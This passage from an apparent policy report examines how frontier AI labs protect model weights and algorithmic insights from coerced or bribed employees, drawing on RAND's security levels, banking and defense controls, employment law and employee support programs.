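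Dual authorization is the control most obviously relevant to model weights, but it failed in a well-known case at Citibank. In August 2020, the bank meant to send Revlon's lenders about $8 million in interest and sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment, but all three misunderstood the same confusing software screen, so the second and third approvals added almost nothing. Each approver needs to see independently what is about to be sent. A lab would repeat Citibank's mistake if it asked for a second signature on a file transfer without showing the signer the file's size or destination.

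Two weeks of leave helps expose fraud because hiding losses takes constant attention. While the person is away, a payment falls due or a customer calls, and a colleague finds the problem. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has repeatedly found that organizations with mandatory leave or job rotation lost less to fraud and caught it sooner. This doesn't prove the leave was responsible, since companies that insist on it are probably careful in other ways. Jérôme Kerviel's managers let him go through 2007 with only a few days off, and his unauthorized trades cost Société Générale €4.9 billion.

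Mandatory leave would do less at a lab, because someone who copies the weights in one night has nothing to maintain afterward. Leave could expose a continuing arrangement, such as an engineer sending out research notes every week, but only if the person covering for her looks closely enough to notice.

### Which measures a lab could copy

Defense mainly vets people, and finance mainly limits what they can do, although each does some of both. The difference is partly practical. A secret is lost once someone reads it and passes it on, so the government wants to be sure it can trust the reader. A payment passes through a few systems where a bank can stop it, and the bank can sometimes recover the money.

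An AI lab has both the bank's problem and the government's. Model weights are more like money in a vault, because they are very large files in known places and the lab can require two people to approve any copy. Algorithmic insights are more like government secrets, because an engineer can memorize them and leave without needing anyone's approval. The lab can limit how many people know each insight, but it still has to trust those people.

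Coercion strengthens the case for the banks' approach, because controls on transactions work whether an employee is dishonest or being threatened. Judging people works best when the danger comes from a lasting trait, such as dishonesty, but a threat can turn an honest employee into a risk overnight.

A company can adopt many of these measures by itself. Others depend on powers that only a government has.

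| Measure | What a lab can do alone | What it needs the state for |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before hiring | References, and criminal and credit checks with the applicant's consent, within state limits | Interviews with neighbors backed by law; intelligence files; criminal penalties for lying on the form |
| Judging foreign ties | Advice and support for staff with relatives at risk | Authority to refuse someone partly because of relatives abroad, which could expose a private employer to a discrimination claim |
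| Continuous vetting | Commercial record searches; monitoring of its own systems | Direct notices from the FBI when an employee is arrested |
| Reporting duties | Contract terms on outside work, approaches and threats | A way to find out whether a contact works for a foreign service |
| Polygraph screening | Almost nothing | An exemption from the 1988 ban |
| Compartments, two-person approval and leave | All of it, at some cost in speed | Nothing |
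| Bars on moving to another firm | Dismissal | A license or shared register that other labs must check |

The FBI's notices come from a service called Rap Back, which tells authorized agencies about new arrests of people enrolled in it. ClearanceJobs Blog (2024) reported that DCSA had enrolled more than 602,000 people and received 2,232 alerts so far that year. A private lab could buy searches of court records instead, which would be slower and less complete. This probably matters little for detecting coercion, since an arrest record rarely reveals that someone is being threatened.

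The last row of the table shows a bigger gap. A broker who leaves a firm under suspicion has a public file that the next firm must read. AI labs have no shared register of this kind, so a researcher who leaves under suspicion can start at a competitor the following month, and the first lab's lawyers will probably advise it to say nothing. A register would help, but it would also prolong the harm from false accusations and be a target for thieves.

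The president's June 2026 memorandum told agencies to help willing AI companies vet personnel, which could let labs draw on some of the government's powers. The most useful help might be a warning that a foreign intelligence service has taken an interest in a particular employee, because the lab has no other way to learn this. Full security clearances for lab staff would be a much larger step. They would normally exclude the many employees who are not US citizens, and they would put details of thousands of AI researchers' debts, medical treatment and relatives into the same kind of files that were stolen from OPM.

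## What frontier labs do, measured against expert security standards

RAND, a US research organization, has written probably the most detailed public guidance on protecting an AI lab's technology from spies. RAND (2024) covers model weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) covers the know-how behind better models. Both reports set out five levels of security matched to five kinds of attacker. They describe what stopping each attacker would probably take but leave labs to decide whether it is worth doing, so a lab that falls short isn't breaking a rule.

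The labs' disclosures show that they worry about insiders, but are too limited for an outsider to tell which security level any lab has reached.

### What RAND asks at each level

The levels are cumulative. The table covers only the measures that concern people and their access.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training; access for relevant groups only, with a log | Mostly technical measures |
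| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular training and fake phishing emails; access for relevant staff, which can mean the whole development team | Need-to-know sharing; exit procedures for people who leave; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access; at least two approvals for changes to sensitive code | Screening of new hires in relevant jobs; formal compartments with codewords and lists of members; software that flags unusual behavior; spot checks |
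| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | An insider-threat program for everyone on the internal network, and a stricter one for people with direct access; occasional integrity tests | Two people for the most sensitive material; monitoring of building entry, travel and communications; reporting of risky relationships; compulsory leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Nobody works with the weights alone; physical protection for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work; travel restrictions; possibly living on site |

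The levels rest on expert judgment, and nobody has tested whether labs at higher levels lose fewer secrets. For the weights report, RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier labs and two specialists in insider threats. The insights report drew on a 20-person workshop in 2025, where only three participants specialized in attacks that work through people.

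RAND's experts also estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each method. They gave criminal syndicates and standard state operations a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with extortion, rising to over 80 percent when a leading state made the target a top priority. They gave amateurs and opportunistic hackers at most a 20 percent chance. Their estimates for bribery were identical. They thought criminals would find it much harder to plant an agent among job applicants, with a 20 percent chance or less.

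Those scores are hard to reconcile with the fact that coercion played a part in about 5 percent of American espionage cases. Both could be right, because the scores concern what would happen if someone tried extortion, and spies may rarely try it. But the experts had little evidence to draw on. RAND's examples of extortion are an accusation that Russia threatened the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers and reports that China intimidated exiles, and neither involves a company.

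### Level 3 and the people who can reach the weights

RAND does not count insiders as attackers until security level 3, although it notes that they are one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2.

At level 3, the public can use a model, but even staff cannot freely read its weights. Employees normally work through software that makes copying the weights difficult. Under RAND's limits, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Setting up a copy in a new data center needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

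A cap on outgoing data may do more against coercion than any check on the employee, because it limits how fast even a coerced engineer can hand over a model's weights. One version in RAND's report gives each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to smuggle out a terabyte of weights. A thief might need less, because a compressed or partial copy can still work well. If a tenth of the data were enough, one person would need about eight years, and 50 people using their full quotas together would need two months.

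The six-monthly screening, like the government's continuous vetting, would find new debts and arrests but probably miss a threat made against an employee. RAND also wants staff to report colleagues' suspicious behavior. It cites a Defense Department study of cases that ended in conviction, which found that people had noticed something concerning before the arrest in almost 40 percent of them. In the rest, nobody is known to have noticed anything.

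Level 4 would put the people with direct access to weights in a program modeled on the nuclear reliability programs described in the previous section, with some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also expects a security team of about 100 people with a veto over other parts of the company, and a company willing to put preventing leaks ahead of speed.

RAND proposes protecting employees against threats and extortion only at level 5, with guards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material. This seems late, given that RAND's experts thought criminal syndicates, the attackers at level 3, had a good chance of succeeding with extortion. The proposal also leaves out employees' relatives abroad.

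In 2024, RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Its experts broadly agreed on levels 1 and 2 but agreed less on each higher level. Some thought level 3 would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

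### Know-how is harder to lock up

An algorithmic insight may be in code, in chat messages or on a whiteboard as well as in employees' memories, and some insights take only half an hour to explain on a call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their levels around compartmentalization. Their example is a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data it uses.

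1. At level 1, she can open the other team's files and read the whole recipe, as can anyone who steals a colleague's login.
2. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of the part she needs.
3. At level 3, a member of the recipe's compartment writes a summary without the techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because no such transfer has happened before.
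4. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked.
5. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. A security officer reviews the summary, and two people carry it to her compartment on removable media.

Someone who coerced Dr. Chen could get the recipe at level 1 but only a summary from level 2 on. Most of that gain comes from an inexpensive change in habits. The later steps mainly make the boundary harder to get around and leaks easier to trace. None of them stops a coerced member of the recipe's own team from describing it from memory.

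The controls at levels 4 and 5 would change the daily lives of staff. At level 4, a lab would compare building-entry logs, trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the contents of messages. Staff with the most sensitive knowledge would have to disclose any relationship that could expose them to coercion. These disclosures could help the lab notice an approach early, but they would also create more records that thieves could steal. Security staff would check bags as people left, and staff could work remotely only from a few approved offices. At level 5, the lab would bar foreign nationals from access to certain insights and might require people to live on site.

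Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think security level 3 is within the range of what defense contractors and other security-conscious companies already do. They admit that levels 4 and 5 would probably reshape how a lab operates, and that some measures may be impossible without government help. Secure buildings and vetting programs can take years to prepare.

### How much smaller access lists help

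Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised each year, whether through a threat, a bribe or anything else. This rate is hypothetical because nobody knows the real one. If people's risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised within a year is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*. The last column gives the chance that at least two are compromised.

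| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

If one person can take the weights alone, cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 reduces the yearly risk from 63 percent to 5 percent. Also requiring two of those 50 to act together reduces it to about 0.1 percent. The two measures work much better together, because a two-person rule among 1,000 people would still leave a 26 percent chance that at least two are compromised. The 0.1 and 26 percent figures are upper limits, since the two people would also have to work for the same adversary and be able to approve the same action.

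Stolen data undermines the assumption that staff members are compromised independently of one another. Suppose the only danger is a breach, for instance at a payroll company, that happens in one year out of 20 and exposes the whole staff. In that year, each person has a 2 percent chance of being compromised, so the average is still 0.1 percent a year. Among 50 people, the chance of at least one compromise falls slightly, to about 3 percent a year, but the chance of at least two rises to 1.3 percent, 11 times the figure in the table. The two people would also be more likely to answer to the same adversary, because whoever holds the file can approach each person listed in it.

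A lab can guard against coercion of its approvers by adding a control that does not depend on people, such as a limit on outgoing data. This would be better than choosing approvers whose risks are less likely to coincide. Two engineers with relatives in the same country are more vulnerable as a pair to that country's police than two who don't share that tie, but assigning approvals by family background would be legally risky and insulting.

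Shortening the list of people able to copy the weights makes each person on it more valuable to an adversary. Anyone who learns the few names knows exactly whom to study. This probably doesn't cancel the benefit. If a lab cut its list from 1,000 people to 50, each person's risk would have to be about 20 times higher before the lab was as exposed as it had been. The added risk to each person is a good reason to keep the list secret, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs to give compartments meaningless codewords and treat the key to them as sensitive.

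### What is on record about each lab

The strongest evidence about Anthropic is the securities filing it made before going public, because US law makes a company liable for false statements in such a filing. In it, Anthropic states as fact that applicants using false identities have targeted the company. Its warning about pressure on employees is weaker evidence because it describes only something that might happen.

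Anthropic also told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to Constantin. This is the company's own account, and it did not specify how often it rechecks people or what would disqualify them. The newspaper also reported, citing a person familiar with the company's plans, that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. The American Prospect found a job posting for an intelligence specialist, paid $180,000 to $230,000, whose work would include tracking "nation-state targeting of the AI sector" and keeping employees ahead of threats. The posting is good evidence that the company wants to do this work, but not that it has started.

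Anthropic has disclosed more about its technical controls. When it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on the data leaving its systems. RAND recommends similar measures. But the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then in force excluded two groups of insiders from the standard's scope: those whom a state had compromised, and those who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights. An engineer whom a foreign government coerces into copying weights could belong to both groups.

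*What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a critic's accusation that, through this exclusion, Anthropic quietly dropped a commitment to strong protection against insiders at ASL-3. "Quietly" is open to dispute, since Anthropic published the revised policy with a list of changes. Narrowing the commitment does not prove that the company weakened its defenses, but it does mean that outsiders cannot cite the standard as a promise to withstand this kind of coercion.

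OpenAI has made the most visible changes to its offices. Constantin, summarizing the Financial Times, describes "tented spaces", turnstiles, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms with different access rules. The same newspaper had reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was restricting discussion of sensitive projects to staff briefed on them, scanning fingerprints at some doors and blocking unapproved internet connections. The company hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security from August 2025, and has also hired from the CIA.

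OpenAI also trains staff to recognize romantic approaches. The German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung (2026) reported on October 15 that the company was warning employees about sexual traps set by intelligence services. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that the company's counterintelligence training covers the subject. The German article relayed another newspaper's story, so the two reports may share one source.

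Former employees describe OpenAI's security less favorably. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people said staff had raised security concerns internally since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some former employees were unsurprised when the company found a recorder in an executive conference room. These sources are unnamed, may have grievances, and may be describing conditions that have since improved. But the alleged bugging happened more than a year after OpenAI hired its new head of security, and the accused engineer worked there, so turnstiles that stop people without a badge would not have helped.

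OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires security controls for models above a certain capability level. It describes access limits and outside audits in general terms and does not specify how many people may access the weights.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's work because it uses RAND's security levels. The 2025 versions recommended level 2 for models that could substantially help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. On paper, level 3 includes RAND's insider-threat program and screening, but the framework only recommends these levels and does not show which controls Google has in place. The clearest public sign of those controls is that the engineer approached in New York knew to call a security team and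 got an answer.

According to Constantin's summary, Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta says it will limit access to a core research team if it judges a model high-risk, but it doesn't give the team's size. Compartmentalizing the lab in a separate building makes accidental leaks less likely, but everyone inside may still be able to learn all of the lab's secrets.

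Hiring figures suggest that the companies are spending more on the problem. Ma cites counts that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm.

| Company | Counterintelligence hires, 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The increase is too large to dismiss, although the companies have been growing quickly and the counts depend on how Revelio classifies each job. Some of these people may investigate foreign governments' misuse of AI models and have little to do with staff. The figures also exclude anyone who left, so they do not show team size.

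Outside groups, such as the Future of Life Institute in its AI Safety Index, have graded the labs' published policies. A company can improve its grade by making clear promises, and the graders do not test whether an employee under pressure could steal the model weights.

### Recommended measures with little or no public record

For level 3, RAND proposes that a lab give a skilled outside team an employee's credentials and see what the team can steal. The results would reveal more about a lab's exposure to coercion than all of its hiring does, but no lab is known to have published any. Evidence that labs follow several other recommendations is equally hard to find in public documents.

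| Recommendation | RAND level | Public record, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caps of 100, 50 and 20 people for different kinds of access | Weights, 3 | No known figures from any lab |
| Screening every six months for people with access | Weights, 3 | Anthropic mentions strict vetting but no interval |
| Software that limits how much data can leave | Weights, 3 and 4 | Anthropic announced limits in 2025; press reports describe blocked connections at OpenAI |
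| Insider testing by an outside team | Weights, 3 | No known published result |
| Reporting relationships that could lead to coercion | Insights, 4 | None known |
| Compulsory leave for people with high-level access | Insights, 4 | None known |
| Physical protection for researchers as well as executives | Weights, 5 | None known in any detail |

A lab may have security measures that it hasn't made public. Announcing how many people can copy its weights would help anyone trying to find those people, and RAND recommends treating details of the security system as sensitive from level 4. Labs could still safely publish some information, such as how often they rescreen people, or an outside assessor's statement that they meet a given level.

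California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". Developers may leave out details to protect trade secrets or security, so a company could satisfy the law with a fairly vague description.

### What a private employer may check

Some of RAND's measures conflict with employment law. A US lab may investigate the people it hires, but it has much less freedom to do so than a government agency deciding on a clearance. Several of the biggest labs are in California, where the limits are tighter than in most states.

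- Criminal records: under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lab that buys a background report must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written consent. Before rejecting her because of it, the lab must give her a copy. In California, most employers cannot ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer, and screening companies generally cannot report convictions more than seven years old.
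- Debts: California bars most employers from using credit reports but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover many lab engineers. A lab could therefore probably find the debt of Dana, the hypothetical engineer, if it appeared in her credit report.
- Health: the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids medical questions before a job offer. A lab can question current employees about their health only if the questions are job-related and necessary for the business. It could not routinely ask everyone about counseling, as the 2015 version of the SF-86 did.
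- Nationality and relatives: federal law forbids discrimination by national origin, so rejecting applicants because they have family in China would invite a lawsuit. The Civil Rights Act makes an exception for jobs with security requirements under a federal statute or executive order, but a lab cannot create that exception by writing its own policy.
- Private life: a California employer can read public posts but usually cannot demand access to a personal social media account. The state constitution's right to privacy also applies to private companies, so a broad duty to report relationships could end up in court.

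Under export controls, a company may need a license before it shows certain technology to a foreign citizen, even inside the United States, so it sometimes has to ask about citizenship. It can still be penalized for asking in the wrong way. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on some non-citizens.

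Labs could legally carry out some form of RAND's six-monthly screening. Federal law lets an employer's consent form cover later checks, but lawyers usually read California's statute on investigative reports as requiring a new notice and signature for each one. If a lab suspects misconduct, federal law lets it hire an outside investigator without warning the employee first. This helps only once a threatened employee has started to comply, because receiving a threat from a stranger is not misconduct.

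Under these rules, a lab can learn about many of the weaknesses that might make someone accept a bribe, such as debt or a conviction. The rules make it much harder to ask about the weaknesses that matter most for coercion, such as family abroad, health or a secret relationship. Labs are freer to control what employees can do. They can log every use of company systems, block large data transfers and require a second approver without knowing anything about employees' families.

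### What the government can share, and whom it can clear

The FBI can brief a company about foreign spies and warn an individual that someone has targeted her, but telling her employer is more complicated. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts when federal agencies can disclose records about citizens and permanent residents without their consent, although it has many exceptions. If the warning is classified, the agency also needs someone at the lab with a clearance to receive it, which is one reason to hire former officials. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 made it easier to share information with companies, but Congress wrote it for technical signs of hacking, not suspicions about a named employee.

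Intelligence Community Directive 191 requires American intelligence agencies, with some exceptions, to try to warn people when they learn of an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. The duty applies to foreigners as well as Americans, so it could in principle cover an engineer's relatives, but it does not cover a threat to reveal an affair.

A lab cannot get its staff cleared just because their work is sensitive. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that the company needs access to classified information. A lab with a classified contract can therefore get clearances for the people working on that contract, while colleagues who train its most valuable models remain uncleared. The Department of Homeland Security can also sponsor clearances for some people who help protect critical infrastructure, but that program exists to share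 threat information with them, not to vet a workforce.

The president's June 2026 memorandum, which told agencies to help willing AI companies vet personnel, could narrow this gap without full clearances. An agency might check names against intelligence files and answer yes or no. But if the answer were no and the reasons were classified, the lab would have to decide whether to reject someone without being able to explain why, and that person would have little chance to correct a mistake.

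### What compartments cost research and oversight

Some of the best ideas in AI research come from combining work by different teams. If Dr. Chen had been able to read the training recipe, she might have noticed an error or a way to improve it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this problem most clearly at level 5, where people in the most sensitive compartments are not allowed to work in any other. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strict controls were effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense.

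Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have roughly tripled what AI developers can do with a given amount of computing power each year. If compartments slowed a lab's research by a tenth, a figure invented for illustration, its yearly gain would be about 2.7 times instead of three. The lab would lose that progress every year, whether or not anyone was spying on it. A theft, which might never happen, could give a rival in a day what took the lab a year or more to discover.

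By that comparison, strict compartments make sense for a few insights that would help a rival a great deal and are hard to rediscover, but not for ideas that competitors will probably find within months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave this judgment to the labs. Need-to-know sharing at level 2 is easier to recommend generally, because it gives much of the protection in Dr. Chen's case and requires her only to send an email and wait.

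Compartments weaken oversight, a harm the calculation leaves out. An employee who does not know about a dangerous project cannot object to it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Compartments could have a stronger effect than these agreements, because even an employee willing to break an agreement cannot reveal a project she never learned about.

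Some measures for catching spies can also expose whistleblowers. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving people slightly different versions of a sensitive document, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. The same method would identify a researcher who showed her copy to a regulator. The alterations could also mislead a safety reviewer who relied on them. Frightened employees may not trust the protections available to whistleblowers, even though SB 53 covers some lab employees who report catastrophic risks and the framework calls for whistleblower protection from level 2.

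A lab could reduce the damage by letting a small group of safety reviewers see into every compartment. This would weaken the main benefit of compartments, because an attacker who coerced one reviewer could learn more than by coercing a researcher in any single team. Having the reviewers read documents in pairs, on machines that cannot export anything, would protect the files, but a reviewer under threat could still repeat what she remembered.

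## Supporting employees, and what suspicion costs

Limits on copying protect model weights whether or not a threatened employee tells anyone. Almost everything else a lab could do, for her or for the next colleague to be threatened, has to wait until she reports the threat, because she is usually the only person at the company who knows about it.

A lab's best chance to stop coercion is probably when a threatened employee decides whether to report it, although nobody has measured this. The lab cannot prevent an adversary from approaching her, and by the time an unusual download sets off an alarm, she has already given in. A report also protects other targets she may not know about. Suppose an adversary threatens five employees. If each has a 50 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 97 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, it falls to 67 percent. These rates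 are invented, and the calculation assumes that the five decide independently, which they would not do if they had all watched a colleague lose her job for speaking up.

An employee who is being threatened has mostly sensible reasons to stay silent. She may lose access to her project while security staff investigate, and a few months away from frontier research can mean missing a promotion. If she is on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled professionals, and the lab dismisses her, she generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. If she holds a clearance, an adjudicator may suspend it while the matter is open. If the threat concerns a secret, reporting it means revealing that secret to a stranger at work. She may also fear that the person threatening her will learn of the report and carry out the threat, and no employer can remove that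 fear entirely.

The Google engineer approached at a New York gym had few of these worries, because nobody had threatened him and he had done nothing wrong. His report shows that Google's reporting channel works in an easy case.

### Whether support reduces insider incidents

Research on supportive employers is mostly about whether employees who feel well treated do less harm, not whether they report threats. The most relevant study is *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), by Moore, Perl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's CERT. They began by rating the insiders in three real incidents from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, closeness to co-workers, and perceived organizational support, which is the belief that an employer values people's work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. Support was low in all three incidents, engagement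 in two and closeness in one. But the researchers had picked incidents in which disgruntled insiders caused harm, so the low support ratings are unsurprising.

They then surveyed members of an information-sharing group for insider-threat specialists in August 2016. One person from each of 23 organizations estimated how supported its staff felt and how often they committed digital theft or sabotage. On the five-point scales, each extra point of support was associated with about one point less misbehavior (a slope of −1.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.71 to −0.41). The association with fair treatment was weaker, with a slope of −0.35.

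This is thin evidence. Only about five of the 23 people answered every question, and the researchers used statistical methods to estimate the missing answers. They acknowledge that their sample was not random. Each person also judged both the employer's harshness and its thefts, so someone who disliked their employer might have rated it badly on both. Even if the link is real, thefts may have made some employers harsher, rather than the reverse.

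Moore and colleagues also simulated an organization of about 1,000 people, roughly 150 of them disgruntled. They assumed that 0.2 percent of the disgruntled would attack each year, which produces about six incidents in 20 years. When the simulated employees became dissatisfied half as fast and recovered 50 percent faster, incidents fell by half. The simulation illustrates the theory but can't confirm it, because the attack rate is an assumption.

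A later article, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, lists practices that should make employees feel supported, including flexible work, fair pay, constructive supervision and employee assistance. It argues that these practices reduce disgruntlement, a common motive for sabotage, theft and espionage. An employee whose parents have had a visit from the police may not be disgruntled. Support could still help her, because she has to trust her employer before she will report the visit, but these studies did not test that separate mechanism.

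A lab could test part of this by sending staff fake job offers and comparing how many they report before and after it promises not to punish anyone. Many companies already run similar tests with fake phishing emails. A lab could not ethically send staff fake threats against their parents.

### Counseling and security clearances

Clearance holders who need counseling face a smaller version of the same choice, and the data on it are better. They have long feared that they will lose their clearance if they get counseling, and the government has published data on how often that happens.

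The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) analyzed 5.4 million clearance decisions from 2012 to 2020. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, 97,000 cases involved psychological issues, and the agency denied or revoked 62 clearances for psychological concerns, about one in 1,560 of those cases. Military Times' *Mental health doesn’t cost troops security clearances, data shows* (2023) gives a slightly later count of 68 cases based on psychological conditions alone.

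DCSA (2024) reports denying or revoking eligibility for a larger group, 1,165 people, over psychological concerns combined with at least one other concern. It adds that it refused nobody solely for seeking care. The Department of War later reviewed 7.7 million cases from 2013 to 2023 and put the figure for psychological conditions combined with other concerns at "barely .01%". The wording is imprecise, but if the figure is a share of all the cases, it comes to about 800 people.

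Fear of seeking treatment is far more common than the clearance figures would justify. In the Defense Department's 2018 health survey, about a third of active-duty troops said that seeking mental health treatment would damage a person's career. Hoge and colleagues surveyed US soldiers and Marines around the start of the Iraq war and found that the fear was most common among those who most needed help. Half of those who screened positive for a mental disorder thought treatment would harm their career, compared with about a quarter of the others. Both surveys asked about careers in general, and a soldier can keep a clearance and still miss a promotion, so the fear is more reasonable than the clearance figures suggest.

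Those figures also leave out people who withdrew, waited months for a decision or avoided treatment. Clearances are rarely denied or revoked for any reason. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a post by a job site for cleared workers, cites 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021, about 0.2 percent. It also reports that GAO, the federal audit office, found that 63 percent of the clearance statistics it reviewed for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete, so small differences between these rates mean little.

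Still, applicants fear the consequences of counseling far more than the recorded outcomes warrant, and a formal promise did not end that fear. Since 1995, an executive order has said that counseling alone cannot count against an applicant, but it also lets officials inquire further when counseling is relevant. ClearanceJobs' *Mental Health and Final Security Clearances* (2022) reported that some applicants still avoided treatment out of fear. A lab that puts a similar promise in its handbook should expect the same unless staff can see how it has treated people who came forward.

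The reassurance does not extend to financial problems. According to the same job site's post, 378 of 486 denials to contractors in 2017 cited them. A clearance holder with Dana's $80,000 debt would have more reason to worry than one who sees a therapist.

### A support program, part by part

Suppose Dana's father calls to say that two police officers came to the apartment and asked about her work. A week later, a stranger tells her that life would be easier for her parents if she helped with a small matter at the lab, but she has not agreed to anything.

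An employee who is being coerced first needs someone to call outside her management line. Her manager decides her bonus and may be the person she least wants to find out. The contact should explain the limits of confidentiality before she describes the problem. If she says she has already copied files, for instance, the company will have to act on it. If the contact promises complete secrecy and then breaks that promise, employees will stop calling.

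Aviation has a well-established model for the promise not to punish prompt reporting. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA had NASA collect the reports because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses.

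A lab could promise that nobody will lose a job, pay or visa sponsorship for reporting a threat within a few days. That promise is harder to extend to an employee who has already handed over a document. Excluding her completely would give her a strong reason to keep complying, but covering her completely would let a thief invent a threat as an excuse. The lab could promise to count an early confession heavily in her favor without guaranteeing the outcome. It should also tell employees that it can't promise immunity from prosecution, which only prosecutors can grant.

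Dana reported before she did anything, so the full promise applies. The lab may still want to take her off sensitive systems for a while. If so, it should keep her on full pay, give her an end date, and tell her team only that she is on temporary assignment. If she were on an H-1B visa, labor rules would generally require the lab to keep paying her during a suspension it chose to impose.

Dana also needs her own lawyer, because the lab's lawyers represent the lab, whose interests may differ from hers as soon as anyone asks whether she broke a rule. An immigration lawyer could also help her petition for green cards for her parents. Because she is a US citizen, they would not have to wait for a place under an annual cap, though the process often takes a year or more and their government might stop them from leaving. A colleague on a work visa cannot petition for his parents, but a lawyer might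 help him make sure that a dispute with the lab would not end his own right to stay.

Emergency money could pay for her parents to travel or move. The lab could also lend her money on ordinary terms to clear the debt that someone else might offer to pay. The loan should not depend on her staying at the lab, because that would make her dependent on the lab instead.

Removing her details from data brokers would do little about this threat, because the government concerned already knows where her parents live, but it would make her own home harder for anyone else to find. In a 2024 test by Consumer Reports, paid removal services deleted only about a third of volunteers' listings on people-search sites within four months, while opting out by hand removed about 70 percent. Since August 2026, California has required registered brokers to act on deletion requests that residents make through a single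 state website. The site is free, and a lab could give its staff an hour to use it.

A security specialist could check the employee's locks, alarms and accounts, and agree with her partner on what to do if a stranger turns up, but this would not protect her parents. Weeks of fear also impair people's judgment, and she may need to talk to a counselor who is not assessing her. Aleksanteri Kivimäki blackmailed Vastaamo patients with their stolen therapy records, so she should sign up for counseling with a private email address, and the lab should not receive the counselor's notes.

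The last part is a link to the FBI. A security officer who already knows an agent can arrange a meeting within a day and find out whether other companies have had similar approaches. Labs have been hiring people with such contacts. Constantin quotes the chief executive of the intelligence company Strider saying that spies target Big Tech "in the same way" as countries. But Dana's interests may differ from the bureau's. Agents might want her to keep the stranger talking, which could lead to an arrest but would also prolong the danger to her parents. Her lawyer should attend the meeting, and her job should not depend on whether she agrees.

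Public evidence of these services at frontier labs is patchy, and most of what exists was designed for other purposes.

| Part | At frontier labs, on the public record | At comparable employers and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential contact | Google's security team takes reports of suspicious approaches; OpenAI has a hotline for misconduct | The National Institutes of Health has an ombuds office outside the management line |
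| No punishment for prompt reports | None known for threats | The FAA's waiver for pilots |
| Legal and immigration help | Anthropic's job postings say it retains an immigration lawyer, for visa applications | MIT paid for the defense of a professor whom prosecutors had charged |
| Emergency money | None known | Army Emergency Relief gives soldiers grants and interest-free loans |
| Removal from data brokers | None known | Federal courts can ask sites to take down judges' home addresses under a 2022 law |
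| Home and family security | Google's and Meta's parent companies disclose spending on top executives | The US Marshals Service provides home alarm systems for federal judges |
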